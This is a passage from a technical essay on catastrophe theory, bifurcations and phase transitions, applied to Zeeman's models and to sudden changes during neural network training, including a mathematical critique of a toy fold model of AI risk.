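When $b$ is negative, there is no jump. With $b=-3$, the equation $x^3+3x=a$ has one solution for every $a$, and raising $a$ from $-2$ to $2$ moves the state smoothly from $-0.60$ to $0.60$. In the borderline case, $b=0$, the solution is $x=\sqrt[3]{a}$. This curve is infinitely steep at $a=0$, so changing $a$ from $-0.001$ to $0.001$ moves the state from $-0.1$ to $0.1$. The state still passes through every value in between, so an infinite slope doesn't imply a catastrophe.

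Zeeman calls $a$ the normal factor, because it pushes the state up or down, and $b$ the splitting factor, because it controls how far apart the two minima are. Changing both can avoid the jump. For example, suppose the state is at $-1.88$, with $a=-1$ and $b=3$. Lowering $b$ to $-3$, raising $a$ to 1, and then raising $b$ back to 3 brings the state to 1.88 without a jump. A liquid can become a gas without boiling by following a similar path.

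Bouchaud's crowd of imitators, with $m=\tanh(F+Jm)$, is a cusp too. For small $m$ its equation is approximately $m^3-3(J-1)m-3F=0$, so the incentive $F$ is the normal factor and the strength of imitation $J$ is the splitting factor. With $J=1.5$ this approximation puts the jump at $F=0.24$, compared with 0.21 for the exact equation. With $J=0.9$ the splitting factor is negative, which is why that crowd changed its mind steeply but without a jump. (Landau's theory of phase transitions in physics uses the same kind of polynomial.)

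### When the state moves

The worked example uses the delay convention, in which the state stays in its minimum until that minimum vanishes. Under the Maxwell convention, the state instead moves at once to whichever minimum is deepest. With $b=3$ it would then jump from $-1.73$ to $1.73$ at $a=0$ and jump back at the same value of $a$, so there would be no hysteresis.

Water can follow either convention. Zeeman rewrites a standard equation for liquids and gases as a cusp, with temperature and pressure as the control variables and density as the state variable. Usually, water boils and steam condenses at the same temperature and pressure, which fits the Maxwell convention. But with care, an experimenter can heat water well past its boiling point before it turns to steam, which is closer to the delay convention.

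The difference comes from noise and time. If random pushes of strength $\sigma$ act on the state, then in the long run the probability of finding it near $x$ is proportional to

$$p(x) \propto e^{-2V(x)/\sigma^2}$$

Take $b=3$ and $a=0.1$, where the upper minimum is deeper by only 0.35. With $\sigma=0.5$ the state is 16 times as likely to be at the upper minimum as at the lower one, and with $\sigma=0.2$ it is about 30 million times as likely. The long-run behaviour therefore follows the Maxwell convention more closely as the noise decreases. But the time needed to cross a barrier of height $h$ grows roughly as $e^{2h/\sigma^2}$. The barrier here is about 2.08, which gives a factor of about $e^{17}$ for $\sigma=0.5$ and $e^{104}$ for $\sigma=0.2$. In practice, a system with very little noise will follow the delay convention, because crossing the barrier takes too long to observe.

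### Signs of a cusp

Researchers usually don't know the potential, so they look for its consequences. Zeeman gives five:

- The state jumps when a control variable changes slightly.
- Repeated trials at the same setting fall into two clusters.
- The middle is inaccessible. With $b=3$, the system never rests between $-1$ and 1.
- There is hysteresis, as in the table above.
- Nearby paths diverge. Hold $a$ at 0.01 in one trial and at $-0.01$ in another, and raise $b$ from $-3$ to 3 in both. The two states start less than 0.01 apart and end at 1.73 and $-1.73$.

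He advised looking for the rest after finding one, and considering a cusp if more than one turned up. According to Rosser, a fold by itself can produce all of these except divergence. But the standard fold has only one minimum, so two clusters and a return jump require a second fold, as in the cusp.

Most of these signs can have other causes. Pass-or-fail scoring can produce a jump. A mixture of two kinds of system, each with a single rest state, also produces two clusters. Hysteresis is better evidence, but a system that responds slowly will also lag behind its control variable in both directions. An experimenter can tell the two apart by changing the control variable more slowly. The slow system's lag then shrinks towards zero, whereas the loop in the worked example keeps a width of 4 in $a$, provided the noise is too weak to carry the state over the barrier.

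### Fitting a cusp to noisy data

A stricter approach is to fit the cusp to measurements and test whether it fits better than simpler curves. *Fitting the Cusp Catastrophe in R* (Grasman, van der Maas and Wagenmakers, 2009) provides software for this, based on a method that Loren Cobb and colleagues developed around 1980.

The measured quantities are unlikely to be the $x$, $a$ and $b$ of the standard polynomial. The software therefore assumes that each of these is a weighted sum of measured quantities. For instance, with measured conditions $X_1$ and $X_2$,

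$$a = a_0 + a_1X_1 + a_2X_2, \qquad b = b_0 + b_1X_1 + b_2X_2$$

For any choice of weights, the cusp model gives each observation a probability density proportional to $e^{-2V/\sigma^2}$. The computer searches for the weights that make the whole set of observations most probable.

The cusp model then has to fit the data better than both a straight line and a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape that rises from one level to another. The comparison with a straight line is too easy, because a cusp will almost always fit a steep rise better, even a smooth one, as Cernevicius (2022) points out in *Stochastic Catastrophe Theory Applications in the Social Sciences*. A logistic curve can be as steep as needed, but it predicts only one typical value at each setting. If the cusp fits clearly better than the logistic curve, the improvement should come from settings where the observations form two clusters.

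Cernevicius illustrates the comparison with 100 simulated observations from a noisy cusp. The Akaike information criterion measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable number, so lower is better. It was 262 for the line, 265 for the logistic curve and 231 for the cusp. The test favoured the cusp because the data came from one. In other simulations the fit sometimes converged to a wrong answer, even with good starting values and a large sample. Cernevicius also cites simulations by Hartelman in which the method needed hundreds of observations to recover the weights reliably, far more than many published applications had.

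Some earlier methods were worse. According to Cernevicius, one popular regression technique could not distinguish catastrophe data from random data, and neither it nor a rival method distinguished minima from maxima. A researcher using either method could therefore count observations in the inaccessible middle as support for a cusp.

The convention also matters for fitting. In *Deep Neural Network in Cusp Catastrophe Model*, Daw and He (2020) trained neural networks to imitate cusp data. When they generated the data with the Maxwell convention, each setting had one typical value, and a network that predicted a single bell curve was sufficient. The same network failed on several well-known experimental datasets in which the same conditions had led to very different results. A network that predicted two bell curves could fit these datasets, and outside the fold lines its two curves nearly coincided,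 as they should. The neural network is only the fitting tool here, so the experiment is not evidence that networks themselves undergo catastrophes.

Even an excellent fit does not establish how the system changes over time. The *cusp* software, which Grasman still maintained in 2024, treats observations as separate snapshots, but hysteresis depends on their order in time. In addition, any smooth, positive probability density $p(x)$ can be reproduced by the potential $V=-\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\ln p$. Data with two clusters therefore always yield a potential with two minima, even if the system that produced the data does not move downhill on it.

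### The dispute of the 1970s

Zeeman also applied the theory to animal and human behaviour. In his best-known example, the control variables are a dog's rage, measured by how far it opens its mouth, and its fear, measured by how far it flattens its ears. Its behaviour ranges from flight to attack. If an attacking dog becomes steadily more afraid, it keeps attacking up to a point and then suddenly runs away. In his model of the stock market, excess demand is the normal factor and the share of stock that speculators hold is the splitting factor, so more speculation makes crashes more severe. He also used the cusp to model national decisions about war and, with a psychotherapist, the butterfly to model anorexia.

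Zeeman admitted that his model of the dog described its behaviour without explaining it. But in the same article he concluded that a catastrophe must describe any process in which a continuously changing force has an abrupt effect. This goes well beyond the theorem, which applies only if the process minimises or maximises some function.

Zahler and Sussmann attacked such applications in *Nature* in 1977 for incorrect reasoning and exaggerated claims. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, Sussmann and Zahler (1978) took a war model by Isnard and Zeeman as their main example and argued that the model's catastrophes merely restated the fact that discontinuities exist. The objection is a good one, because drawing a folded surface to match an observed jump does not explain why the jump occurs.

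Zeeman's study of riots at Gartree Prison in 1972 shows what could go wrong when he added data to his models. As Rosser describes it, Zeeman measured the prisoners' "alienation" by adding up punishments and segregations, and their "tension" by adding up sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. He then read two cusp surfaces into a scatter of points. Critics called the variables arbitrary and the statistics improper, and Rosser thinks they were mostly right.

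Rosser also lists several mathematical objections:

- Many of the applications had no demonstrated potential.
- Some of them used time as a control variable, which the theory does not allow.
- The seven elementary types are only a small subset of the bifurcations that dynamical systems can undergo.

Defenders of the theory quickly wrote to *Nature*, among them Berry in *In support of catastrophe theory* (1977), and Zahler answered them in *Catastrophe theory reply* (1978). According to the reference list of *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, the letters identified many errors and misquotations in the 1977 critique, and Zahler's answer added new ones. In 1980 Oliva and Capdeville argued that the critics were rejecting what was valuable in the theory along with its faults.

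Rosser largely agrees with them. Sussmann and Zahler had also argued that local measurements can never verify a surface's global form, because a surface can be fitted to any set of points. Rosser replies that this would rule out testing any nonlinear statistical model. He also cites a 1986 fold model of trout in the Great Lakes, which a researcher used to study how to maximise catches without causing a collapse. *Catastrophe theory and its critics* concedes that practical results have been limited and defends the theory mainly on philosophical grounds.

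The two sides disagreed less about physics. Even Zahler and Sussmann accepted applications in areas such as structural mechanics, where researchers can derive the potential from known laws. Zeeman's buckling beam is one example. Compression gives the beam two stable shapes, bent up or bent down, and a load can make it snap from the upward shape to the downward one. The potential is the beam's energy, so engineers don't have to infer it from the snap.

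### Model size has no memory

The assumption of a potential fits a neural network in training better than it fits a prison. For a network of fixed size, gradient descent approximates continuous downhill motion on the loss in discrete steps, although random batches add noise and developers often stop training before the network comes to rest.

Catastrophe theory is harder to apply when the network's size changes. A network with 6 billion parameters has a different set of state variables from one with 1.5 billion, so their losses aren't one potential whose shape changes gradually. A researcher could instead compare the networks through a quantity they share, such as the loss on addition problems, but would then have to show that this quantity moves downhill on a potential of its own.

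The lack of memory is a more basic obstacle. Grasman and colleagues describe hysteresis as memory for the path a system has taken, but a large model trained from scratch has no earlier minimum to stay in. The delay convention is therefore meaningless along this axis, and hysteresis is undefined rather than absent. Training the models in reverse order of size would give the same curve, apart from random variation.

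The Maxwell convention doesn't obviously apply either, because a training run goes downhill from wherever it starts and may stop in a minimum that isn't the deepest.

The cusp can at least show where independent runs would end if each started at a random state and moved downhill. Here $b=3$, and the starting states are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A run ends in the upper minimum if it starts above the maximum that separates the two minima. When $a$ is below $-2$, no run ends there, because the upper minimum doesn't exist. The share of runs that end there jumps to about 16% just above $a=-2$, then rises gradually to 36% at $a=-1$, 50% at 0, 64% at 1 and 84% just before $a=2$. Above 2, every run ends in the upper minimum.

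This resembles the addition results of Zhao and colleagues, in which successful runs also appeared abruptly and then, for the most part, gradually became more common. If $a$ stood for network size, the first successes would mark a fold, but the size at which most runs succeed would not correspond to any special feature of the potential. The resemblance is suggestive but weak, because other mechanisms could produce two groups with changing shares, and the simple cusp can't reproduce the dip in the success rate on the counting task.

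To test for hysteresis in size, an experimenter would have to take one network through a range of sizes. One could train a small network, then add units while keeping what it has learned, and train it again at each new size until an ability appears. One could then remove units in small steps, training the network again after each step. Each round of training would have to be long enough for the network to settle. If the ability survived well below the size at which it had appeared, that would be a hysteresis loop. Even then, the loop would not prove that the network had passed through a fold, because adding units also adds directions in which the loss can fall. The network could leave its old rest state along one of these new directions without a minimum merging with a maximum.

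### A fold applied to AI risk

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies catastrophe theory to AI risk, combining the mathematical meaning of "catastrophe" with the everyday one. It examines how the chance of crossing a fold relates to the chance of extremely large harm.

In the model, a single number $x$ describes the state of an AI system, for example its degree of misalignment. The control variable $\alpha$ could be computing power, the intensity of attacks on the system or something else, and Perrier leaves the choice open. The potential is

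$$V(x) \approx x^3 - \alpha x$$

The system rests in a safe state near $x=0$ as long as $\alpha$ is below a threshold $\alpha_c$. Above the threshold, the system jumps to a distant state, and the harm $Y$ increases with the distance to that state. Because $\alpha$ fluctuates randomly, it sometimes crosses the threshold.

Perrier assumes the potential, the threshold, the safe state, the distant state and the link between distance and harm. The paper contains no measurements of an AI system. It presents the construction as a toy model and leaves the mapping onto real systems to future work.

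The polynomial also doesn't fit the story. Its slope is $3x^2-\alpha$, so when $\alpha$ is negative there is no minimum, and therefore no safe state. When $\alpha$ is positive there is a minimum at $x=\sqrt{\alpha/3}$, which moves gradually away from zero as $\alpha$ increases. At $\alpha=0.03$ it is only at 0.1. This is a fold in which a minimum appears as $\alpha$ increases, whereas a jump to a distant state needs a minimum to disappear and another to exist far away.

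The main theorem has a further problem. It equates the chance of harm greater than $y$ with the chance that $\alpha$ exceeds its threshold by some margin $\eta(y)$:

$$\Pr(Y>y) = \Pr\big(\alpha \ge \alpha_c + \eta(y)\big), \qquad \eta(y)\to 0 \text{ as } y\to\infty$$

As $y$ grows, the right-hand side approaches the chance of crossing the threshold, which Perrier takes to be positive. But if the harm is always finite, the left-hand side must approach zero, so the two can't be equal for all large $y$. To get large harms near the threshold, the proof assumes that the distant state goes to infinity as $\alpha$ decreases towards $\alpha_c$. The worst outcomes would then occur when $\alpha$ had only just crossed the threshold, and raising $\alpha$ further would reduce the harm.

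The polynomial actually gives square-root growth, so extreme harm requires $\alpha$ to go far past the threshold. If harm is proportional to $x^2$, for example, it is proportional to $\alpha$ above the threshold, and very large harms are only as common as very large values of $\alpha$. The fold then adds nothing to the tail of the distribution, and estimating the risk would require data on $\alpha$ that the paper doesn't have.

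## Bifurcations and sudden drops in loss during training

In a single training run, each step starts from the weights left by the previous one, which is not true of a series of separately trained models. The loss can stay almost level for thousands of steps and then fall quickly. Such a fall is a bifurcation only if a control variable passes a critical value, but in many runs the architecture, the training data and the loss function never change, so none of them can be that variable.

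### Bifurcations with and without a potential

Suppose that the state $x$ of a system changes at a rate that depends on the state itself and on a control variable $c$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x;c)$$

The system rests wherever $f$ is zero. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of these rest states or of cycles, so the definition doesn't require a potential.

The eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at a rest state give the rates at which a tiny deviation from that state grows or shrinks. The rest state is stable if they all have negative real parts. In a system that moves downhill on a potential, these eigenvalues are the curvatures of the potential with their signs reversed, so a minimum loses its stability when a curvature reaches zero. Without a potential, the eigenvalues can also be complex. The deviation then rotates as it grows, and a repeating cycle can replace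 the rest state.

A saddle-node bifurcation creates or destroys a pair of rest states:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a - x^2$$

This is the fold again, written as a rate of change. When $a$ falls through zero, a system resting at $\sqrt a$ no longer has an equilibrium nearby, so its state jumps. Raising $a$ through zero creates the pair of equilibria, but this doesn't affect a system resting elsewhere.

In a pitchfork bifurcation, one rest state loses its stability and two new ones branch off from it:

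$$\frac{dx}{dt} = bx - x^3$$

The pitchfork is the cusp with its normal factor set to zero. For negative $b$, the only rest state is $x=0$. For positive $b$, that state is unstable and there are two stable ones, at $\sqrt b$ and $-\sqrt b$. As $b$ rises past zero, the state moves away from zero continuously, reaching $\pm0.1$ at $b=0.01$ and $\pm0.2$ at $b=0.04$. A pitchfork requires exact symmetry between $x$ and $-x$. If the system slightly favours one side, the state moves to that side along a smooth curve, and the other branch appears separately through a saddle-node bifurcation.

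Period doubling affects systems that move in steps, and systems that are already cycling. In steps, its simplest form is

$$x_{t+1} = -(1+c)\,x_t + x_t^3$$

When $c$ is slightly below zero, each step overshoots zero and lands a little closer to it on the other side. When $c$ is slightly above zero, each step lands a little farther away, until the state alternates between $\sqrt c$ and $-\sqrt c$. The size of this oscillation also grows gradually from zero as $c$ increases.

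In the last two formulas, the cubic term limits the growth. With the opposite sign, it would speed up the growth, and the state would jump away as soon as zero lost its stability. So a saddle-node always produces a jump when a stable state disappears, but whether a pitchfork or a period doubling does depends on the sign of the cubic term.

Gradient descent can undergo period doubling because it takes finite steps and may overshoot the bottom of a valley. A system that flows continuously downhill never cycles, so its period can't double.

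### A sudden drop on a fixed landscape

The simplest network with a long plateau and a sudden drop has one input, one output and two weights. It multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and training should make the product equal to a target $s$. For an input of 1, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac12\,(s - w_1w_2)^2$$

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli analysed deep linear networks, the family to which this one belongs, in 2014. Call the product $u$, the strength that the network has learned so far. With very small steps, gradient descent changes $w_1$ at the rate $w_2(s-u)$ and $w_2$ at the rate $w_1(s-u)$. If the weights start out equal they stay equal, and then

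$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

With $s=1$, the learned strength develops as follows from two different starting values.

| Time | Strength, starting at 0.0001 | Strength, starting at 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.00003 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 1.000 | 0.996 |

The network reaches half strength at $t=4.6$ from the larger start and at $t=9.2$ from the smaller one. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2 units of time in both cases. An even smaller start would lengthen the plateau but not the rise, so the rise would look steeper on a graph of the whole run.

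The plateau comes from a saddle at $w_1=w_2=0$. The slope there is zero, but the loss falls if both weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. When a network starts close to the saddle, $u$ grows exponentially, by a factor of about 7.4 per unit of time. While $u$ is a millionth or a thousandth, this growth barely affects the loss. When $u$ gets close to 1, the remaining error is small and learning slows.

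The landscape doesn't change at any point. The saddle was unstable before training began, the minimum already existed, and $s$ stayed at 1, so there was no bifurcation. The same network does have one if somebody changes $s$. With equal weights $w$, the equation for a single weight is

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = sw - w^3$$

which is a pitchfork with $s$ as the control variable and $s=0$ as the critical value. Training at $s=1$ takes place entirely on one side of it.

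This example also weakens one of Zeeman's signs of a catastrophe. At $t=6$ the two runs in the table have strengths of 0.94 and 0.002. A researcher who stopped many runs at that time could find two clusters with little in between, even though every run would eventually have reached the same result. Two clusters are evidence of two stable states only if the runs have settled, because runs that seem to have failed may otherwise just need more time.

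Larger linear networks can pass several saddles in turn, and the loss plateaus near each one before dropping. *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) compares the delay before grokking to these plateaus.

### Induction heads

Olsson and colleagues' 2022 study of induction heads is the best-known report of a jump during the training of language models. According to Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, they examined 34 transformers and found a sharp improvement in the use of earlier context in every model with more than one layer. They measured how much lower a model's loss is on tokens late in a text than on tokens near its beginning. The difference was less than 0.15 before the change and about 0.4 after it, regardless of model size. Because the loss is logarithmic, a difference of 0.4 means that the model gives a typical late token about 1.5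 times as much probability as a typical early one.

The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. A head in an early layer records the preceding token at each position. The induction head, in a later layer, uses this record to find the token to copy. The early heads form first during training. A one-layer model can't chain two heads this way, which fits the finding that such models don't show the change.

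The dependence of one head on another resembles the product $w_1w_2$. If either factor is close to zero, improving the other hardly lowers the loss, and the network stays near a saddle for a long time. Escape from a saddle is therefore a plausible explanation for the jump. The comparison is loose, though, because the early heads must lower the loss somewhat before the induction heads exist, perhaps by helping with simpler predictions.

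Kendiukhov describes the event as a phase change but identifies neither a critical value nor a rest state that lost its stability. Experiments could help distinguish a bifurcation from an escape from a saddle. If the model is escaping from a saddle, weakening the relevant connections at the start should delay the jump roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the factor by which they are weakened. If the jump is a bifurcation, holding the control variable below its critical value should prevent the jump however long training lasts, but someone must first propose a control variable before this can be tested.

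Later work on other circuits hasn't settled the matter. Kendiukhov recounts a study of the circuits that form when a model continues training on new facts. The model quickly built a rough circuit, then mostly refined the circuit's computations after a "phase shift point". The ability to extract a fact developed first in the middle and deep layers and later in the lower ones. These observations describe the order of events, but the pace of reorganisation can change without a change in stability.

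### What could act as a control variable?

Developers often lower the step size on a schedule during training, and they may change the mixture of data. If the loss drops just after such a change, the change may have caused the drop. In a run without such changes, every quantity that changes is part of the network's state.

*Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (Essex, Janson and colleagues, 2025) states that a learning network with fixed settings has no bifurcations, because its weights are state variables that follow one path through a fixed system. The way around this is to divide the system into a slow part and a fast part. If the fast part settles before the slow part has moved much, the slow part can serve as a control variable for the fast part.

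A Hopfield network divides naturally in this way. It consists of neurons that all influence one another, and it recalls a stored pattern by settling into a rest state. With fixed weights $\omega_{ij}$ and no outside input, the activity $x_i$ of neuron $i$ obeys

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt'} = -x_i + g\sum_j F(\omega_{ij})\,F(x_j)$$

where $F$ is an S-shaped function and $g$ sets the strength of the connections. During learning, the weight between two neurons drifts upwards when their activities have the same sign and downwards when they differ. Essex and colleagues presented six random patterns in rotation to a network of 81 neurons, which has 3,240 distinct weights. They froze the weights at successive times $t$ and worked out the rest states of each frozen network. The control variable is therefore $t$, the stage of learning, while the network recalls patterns on a separate clock, $t'$.

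At first the network's only rest state was zero activity, so it had no memories. At $t=6.5$ this state became unstable in a pitchfork bifurcation, and two new rest states appeared. A rough calculation reproduces this timing. Near zero activity, the neurons' influence on each other outweighs their tendency to return to rest once the largest eigenvalue of the matrix $F(\omega_{ij})$ exceeds about 2.4. While the network is shown its first pattern, each weight changes by about 1/300 per unit of time, so it reaches a size of about 0.02 at $t=6.5$. With 80 such connections per neuron, the largest eigenvalue is then about 2.4.

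After that, new memories formed through saddle-node bifurcations, for example at $t=22.9$ and $t=35.9$. These bifurcations also destroyed memories. Around $t=509$, two stable states merged with their unstable partners and disappeared, although the training patterns hadn't changed. By $t=2000$, the network had lost its separate memory of one of the six patterns, and that pattern led to the same state as three others. When trained on another set of six random patterns, the network ended up with a separate memory for each.

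These saddle-node bifurcations are catastrophes in the mathematical sense. Because the weights are symmetric, the frozen network settles into minima of an energy function. If a memory's minimum vanishes, trying to recall that memory takes the network to a distant state.

For a network of three neurons, Essex and colleagues could map every combination of weights at which the pitchfork occurs. These combinations form a surface in three-dimensional space. During learning, the weights crossed this surface at about $t=48$, crossed back at 52 and crossed it again at 79. The network gained two stable states at the first crossing, lost them at the second and gained two others at the third. Nobody could draw such a surface for the 81-neuron network, so the evidence there comes from following individual rest states.

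These results all concern small networks with a simple learning rule, and the measured events are changes in recall rather than drops in loss. They don't carry over directly to a typical language model, which passes its input through a fixed number of layers once for each token, without waiting for its activity to settle. Bifurcations have been linked to loss in other recurrent networks. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (Itin, 2026) cites work by Eisenmann and colleagues (2023) in which certain bifurcations made the gradients explode or vanish and could explain sudden jumps in loss. However, a sudden change in loss is not reliable evidence of a bifurcation. Essex and colleagues criticise an earlier study for using such changes to detect bifurcations, and the two-weight network supports their criticism.

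### A pitchfork in a probe

Yang proposes that networks form features, the internal directions that correspond to recognisable concepts, through pitchfork bifurcations. The derivation applies to a probe attached to the network, not to the network itself, and the probe does not affect the network's training. The probe fits $K$ round bell curves of equal width to the network's internal activations, learning their centres and their shared precision $\beta$, which is one divided by the square of the width.

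When the curves are wide, the best arrangement is to put all the centres in the same place, at the average activation. Let $\sigma_i^2$ be the variance of the activations along their $i$-th principal direction. The curvature of the probe's loss for moving the centres apart in that direction is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\beta}{K}\left(1-\beta\sigma_i^2\right)$$

This first reaches zero in the direction of greatest variance, at $\beta_c = 1/\sigma_1^2$. The centres therefore separate when the curves become narrower than the standard deviation of the activations in that direction. If that standard deviation is 2, the critical precision is 0.25, which corresponds to a width of 2. The control variable is the ratio $\beta/\beta_c$, which changes during training because the probe adjusts $\beta$ while the network alters the spread of its activations.

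Yang confirmed the formula's critical value to four decimal places on toy data. As $\beta$ rose, the centres did not visibly separate until it was about 30% above the critical value, because the split had to grow from tiny random differences. When $\beta$ fell again, they merged within 4% of the critical value. Yang then lowered $\beta$ on a network trained on small photographs. The centres retraced their path and merged when the network's own training was switched off, but the network kept its features when training was left on.

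The connection with sudden changes in the network is much weaker. In small transformers learning modular addition, the ratio crossed 1 at about step 37, but grokking came at about step 8,900. Without weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), the ratio crossed 1 just as early, but the networks had not grokked after 50,000 steps. Yang interprets the interval as a slow escape from a saddle after the crossing. Even if this is right, the bifurcation doesn't explain when or whether grokking happens.

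The critical value describes the model's activations, but whether and when the probe crosses it also depends on the probe's initial precision, which the experimenter chooses. Yang attached the probe directly to a middle layer of Pythia-160M, an openly available language model with 160 million parameters, and to a small GPT in training. In both cases the ratio was above 1 from the beginning, so there was no crossing. For Pythia, the natural logarithm of $\beta$ started at $-2.5$, and the critical value was about $-5.1$. If the probe had started at $-6$ and grown past $-5.1$, it would have crossed the critical value without any change in the language model.

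Yang therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units. The language model was fully trained and frozen, so any bifurcation happened in the autoencoder. The autoencoder had 2,048 units and trained for 20,000 steps. Yang scored each unit by the share of its 100 most strongly activating tokens that belonged to the most common part of speech, such as nouns. A random set of tokens would score 0.22.

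Before about step 200, a unit's score barely predicted its final score. Yang places the onset of the bifurcation at step 261, where a measure of the scatter within word classes peaks. By step 1,000, the rank correlation between units' current and final scores was 0.41. The top tenth of units at that point finished with an average score of 0.82, and the bottom tenth with 0.47.

Yang calls this a feature lottery, because early chance differences seem to determine which units become easy to interpret. The result could help researchers spot promising units early. It is modest evidence for a pitchfork bifurcation, because early scores would also predict late ones if each unit specialised gradually at its own pace.

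### When the steps are too large for the curvature

The best-measured bifurcation in training depends on the step size. In a valley with curvature $\lambda$, plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step. The distance shrinks when $\eta\lambda$ is between 0 and 2. When $\eta\lambda = 2$, the factor is $-1$, the critical value for period doubling.

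Momentum, which averages recent gradients, raises the limit on $\eta\lambda$, the step size times the largest curvature of the loss, from 2 to 38 at the common setting of 0.9. Itin uses the ratio $R$ of $\eta\lambda$ to this limit as the control variable. Changing the step size changes $R$, but $R$ can also rise at a fixed step size. In many runs that use all the training data at every step, the curvature grows until $R$ reaches 1, and training then continues with the parameters oscillating along the direction of largest curvature. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

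A perfectly quadratic valley does not stop the oscillation. On a linear problem with 7,850 parameters and constant curvature, plain momentum diverged in all 39 of Itin's runs above the limit. With either of two modified rules that shorten large steps, all 39 runs instead settled into a stable alternation between two points, with the amplitude the theory predicted.

In a real network the curvature varies from place to place, which can limit the oscillation even without a modified rule. If the parameters swing a distance $\delta$ to either side of a point in the steepest direction, the average of the loss at the two ends is approximately

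$$L + \tfrac12\,\delta^2\lambda$$

The oscillation therefore acts as a penalty on curvature and pushes the network towards flatter regions, where $R$ falls back to 1.

Itin also measured what happens when $R$ rises gradually through 1, using a small image classifier with about 118,000 parameters. After training the classifier, Itin made a copy, displaced it slightly in the steepest direction, and then adjusted the step size so that $R$ rose at a chosen rate.

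Below the limit, the displacement shrinks by about 5% per step. If $R$ starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.003 per step, it reaches 1 after 167 steps, when the displacement is several thousand times smaller. Above the limit, the displacement has to grow back before the instability is visible. For very slow increases in $R$, the theory predicts that the displacement regains its original size at $R=1.080$ if $R$ started at 0.5, and at $R=1.118$ if $R$ started at 0.1. Across 81 runs, a linear formula that used the measured curvature exactly predicted the step at which the displacement regained its original size. Itin excluded three further runs.

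This delay complicates the hysteresis test described for the cusp, in which an experimenter changes the control variable more slowly to tell real hysteresis from a slow response. Without noise, the delay does not shrink to zero as the change slows, because a slower approach to the limit also gives the displacement more time to shrink. A pitchfork or period doubling without real hysteresis can therefore produce a loop, in which the oscillation appears late as $R$ rises and disappears near the limit as $R$ falls.

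Adding noise helps distinguish the cases. When Itin added a little noise to the gradients, the instability appeared at about the same $R$ for all starting values up to 0.5, and with more noise it appeared as soon as $R$ passed 1. Ordinary training on random batches is noisy, which should reduce the delay.

The theory is less accurate when the curvature rises by itself. In Itin's runs with ResNet-32, an image network with many more layers, $R$ overshot the limit by more when the curvature rose faster, as predicted, but by a larger amount than the theory allows. Itin did not find out why. With steps two or four times the initial limit, plain momentum failed in all ten runs: five diverged, and five collapsed to nearly the same output for every image. Crossing this limit can therefore change the loss suddenly, but in these runs it made the loss worse. Itin also trained a language model with 51.5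 million parameters, but only to compare optimisers, and did not measure the delay in it.

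## Phase transitions: what grokking shows when the size of the task is varied

Unlike a bifurcation, which can happen in a system with a single state variable, a phase transition requires a large number of interacting parts. Claiming that a network has gone through a phase transition therefore implies that the change should keep getting sharper as the system grows. Researchers have come closest to testing this prediction with grokking, because the arithmetic tasks on which networks grok come in a series of sizes.

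### First-order and continuous transitions

In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. When water boils, for example, its density drops from that of the liquid to that of the vapour, and the two phases can coexist at the boiling point. In a continuous transition, the order parameter begins to change from zero without a jump at a critical point, where its curve is singular. Fluctuations grow without limit as the system approaches that point. Iron loses its magnetisation in this way at about 770 °C.

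Both definitions hold exactly only for infinite systems. Suppose a magnet consists of $N$ spins, each pointing up ($+1$) or down ($-1$). At temperature $T$, measured in units of energy, the probability of a configuration with energy $E$ is proportional to $e^{-E/T}$. Because there are finitely many configurations, the average magnetisation varies smoothly with temperature and magnetic field, just as averages over texts of limited length vary smoothly with the sampling temperature.

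### A magnet in which every spin acts on every other

The Curie–Weiss model is a simple magnet that has both kinds of transition. Every spin acts on every other with the same strength. In the notation of *Statistical Physics* (2013), a course for engineering students, the energy is

$$E = -B\sum_i s_i - \frac{J}{2N}\sum_{i\neq j}s_is_j$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th spin, $B$ is the external field and $J$ is the strength of the interaction. Let $m$ be the average of all the spins. The double sum equals $N^2m^2-N$, so apart from a constant the energy is $-N(Bm+Jm^2/2)$. It depends on nothing but $m$.

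To find the probability of each $m$, it remains to count the configurations that have this average. There are roughly $e^{NS(m)}$ of them, where

$$S(m) = -\frac{1+m}{2}\ln\frac{1+m}{2}-\frac{1-m}{2}\ln\frac{1-m}{2}$$

is the entropy per spin. Multiplying the count by $e^{-E/T}$ gives

$$p(m)\propto e^{-Nf(m)/T},\qquad f(m) = -Bm-\frac{J}{2}m^2-T\,S(m)$$

The function $f$ is the free energy per spin. Its energy terms favour aligned spins, while the entropy term favours an average near zero, because far more configurations have such an average. As $N$ grows, almost all the probability concentrates at the deepest minimum of $f$. Setting the slope of $f$ to zero gives $m=\tanh((B+Jm)/T)$, which is also the equation for Bouchaud's crowd.

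For small $m$, the free energy is approximately

$$f(m)\approx \text{constant} - Bm+\frac{T-J}{2}m^2+\frac{T}{12}m^4$$

Multiplying by $3/T$ turns this into the cusp potential, with normal factor $a=3B/T$ and splitting factor $b=3(J-T)/T$. The tip of the cusp lies at the critical temperature and zero field, as *Cusp singularity in mean field Ising model* (2017) also finds. Landau's theory of phase transitions assumes such a polynomial near a system's critical point, without deriving it from the system's parts.

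At zero field, the magnet has a continuous transition as the temperature falls through $J$. The minimum at zero splits in two, and the magnetisation grows from zero, reaching 0.17 at $T=0.99J$ and 0.53 at $0.9J$. At temperatures below $J$, reversing the field causes a first-order transition, because the deepest minimum switches from one side to the other.

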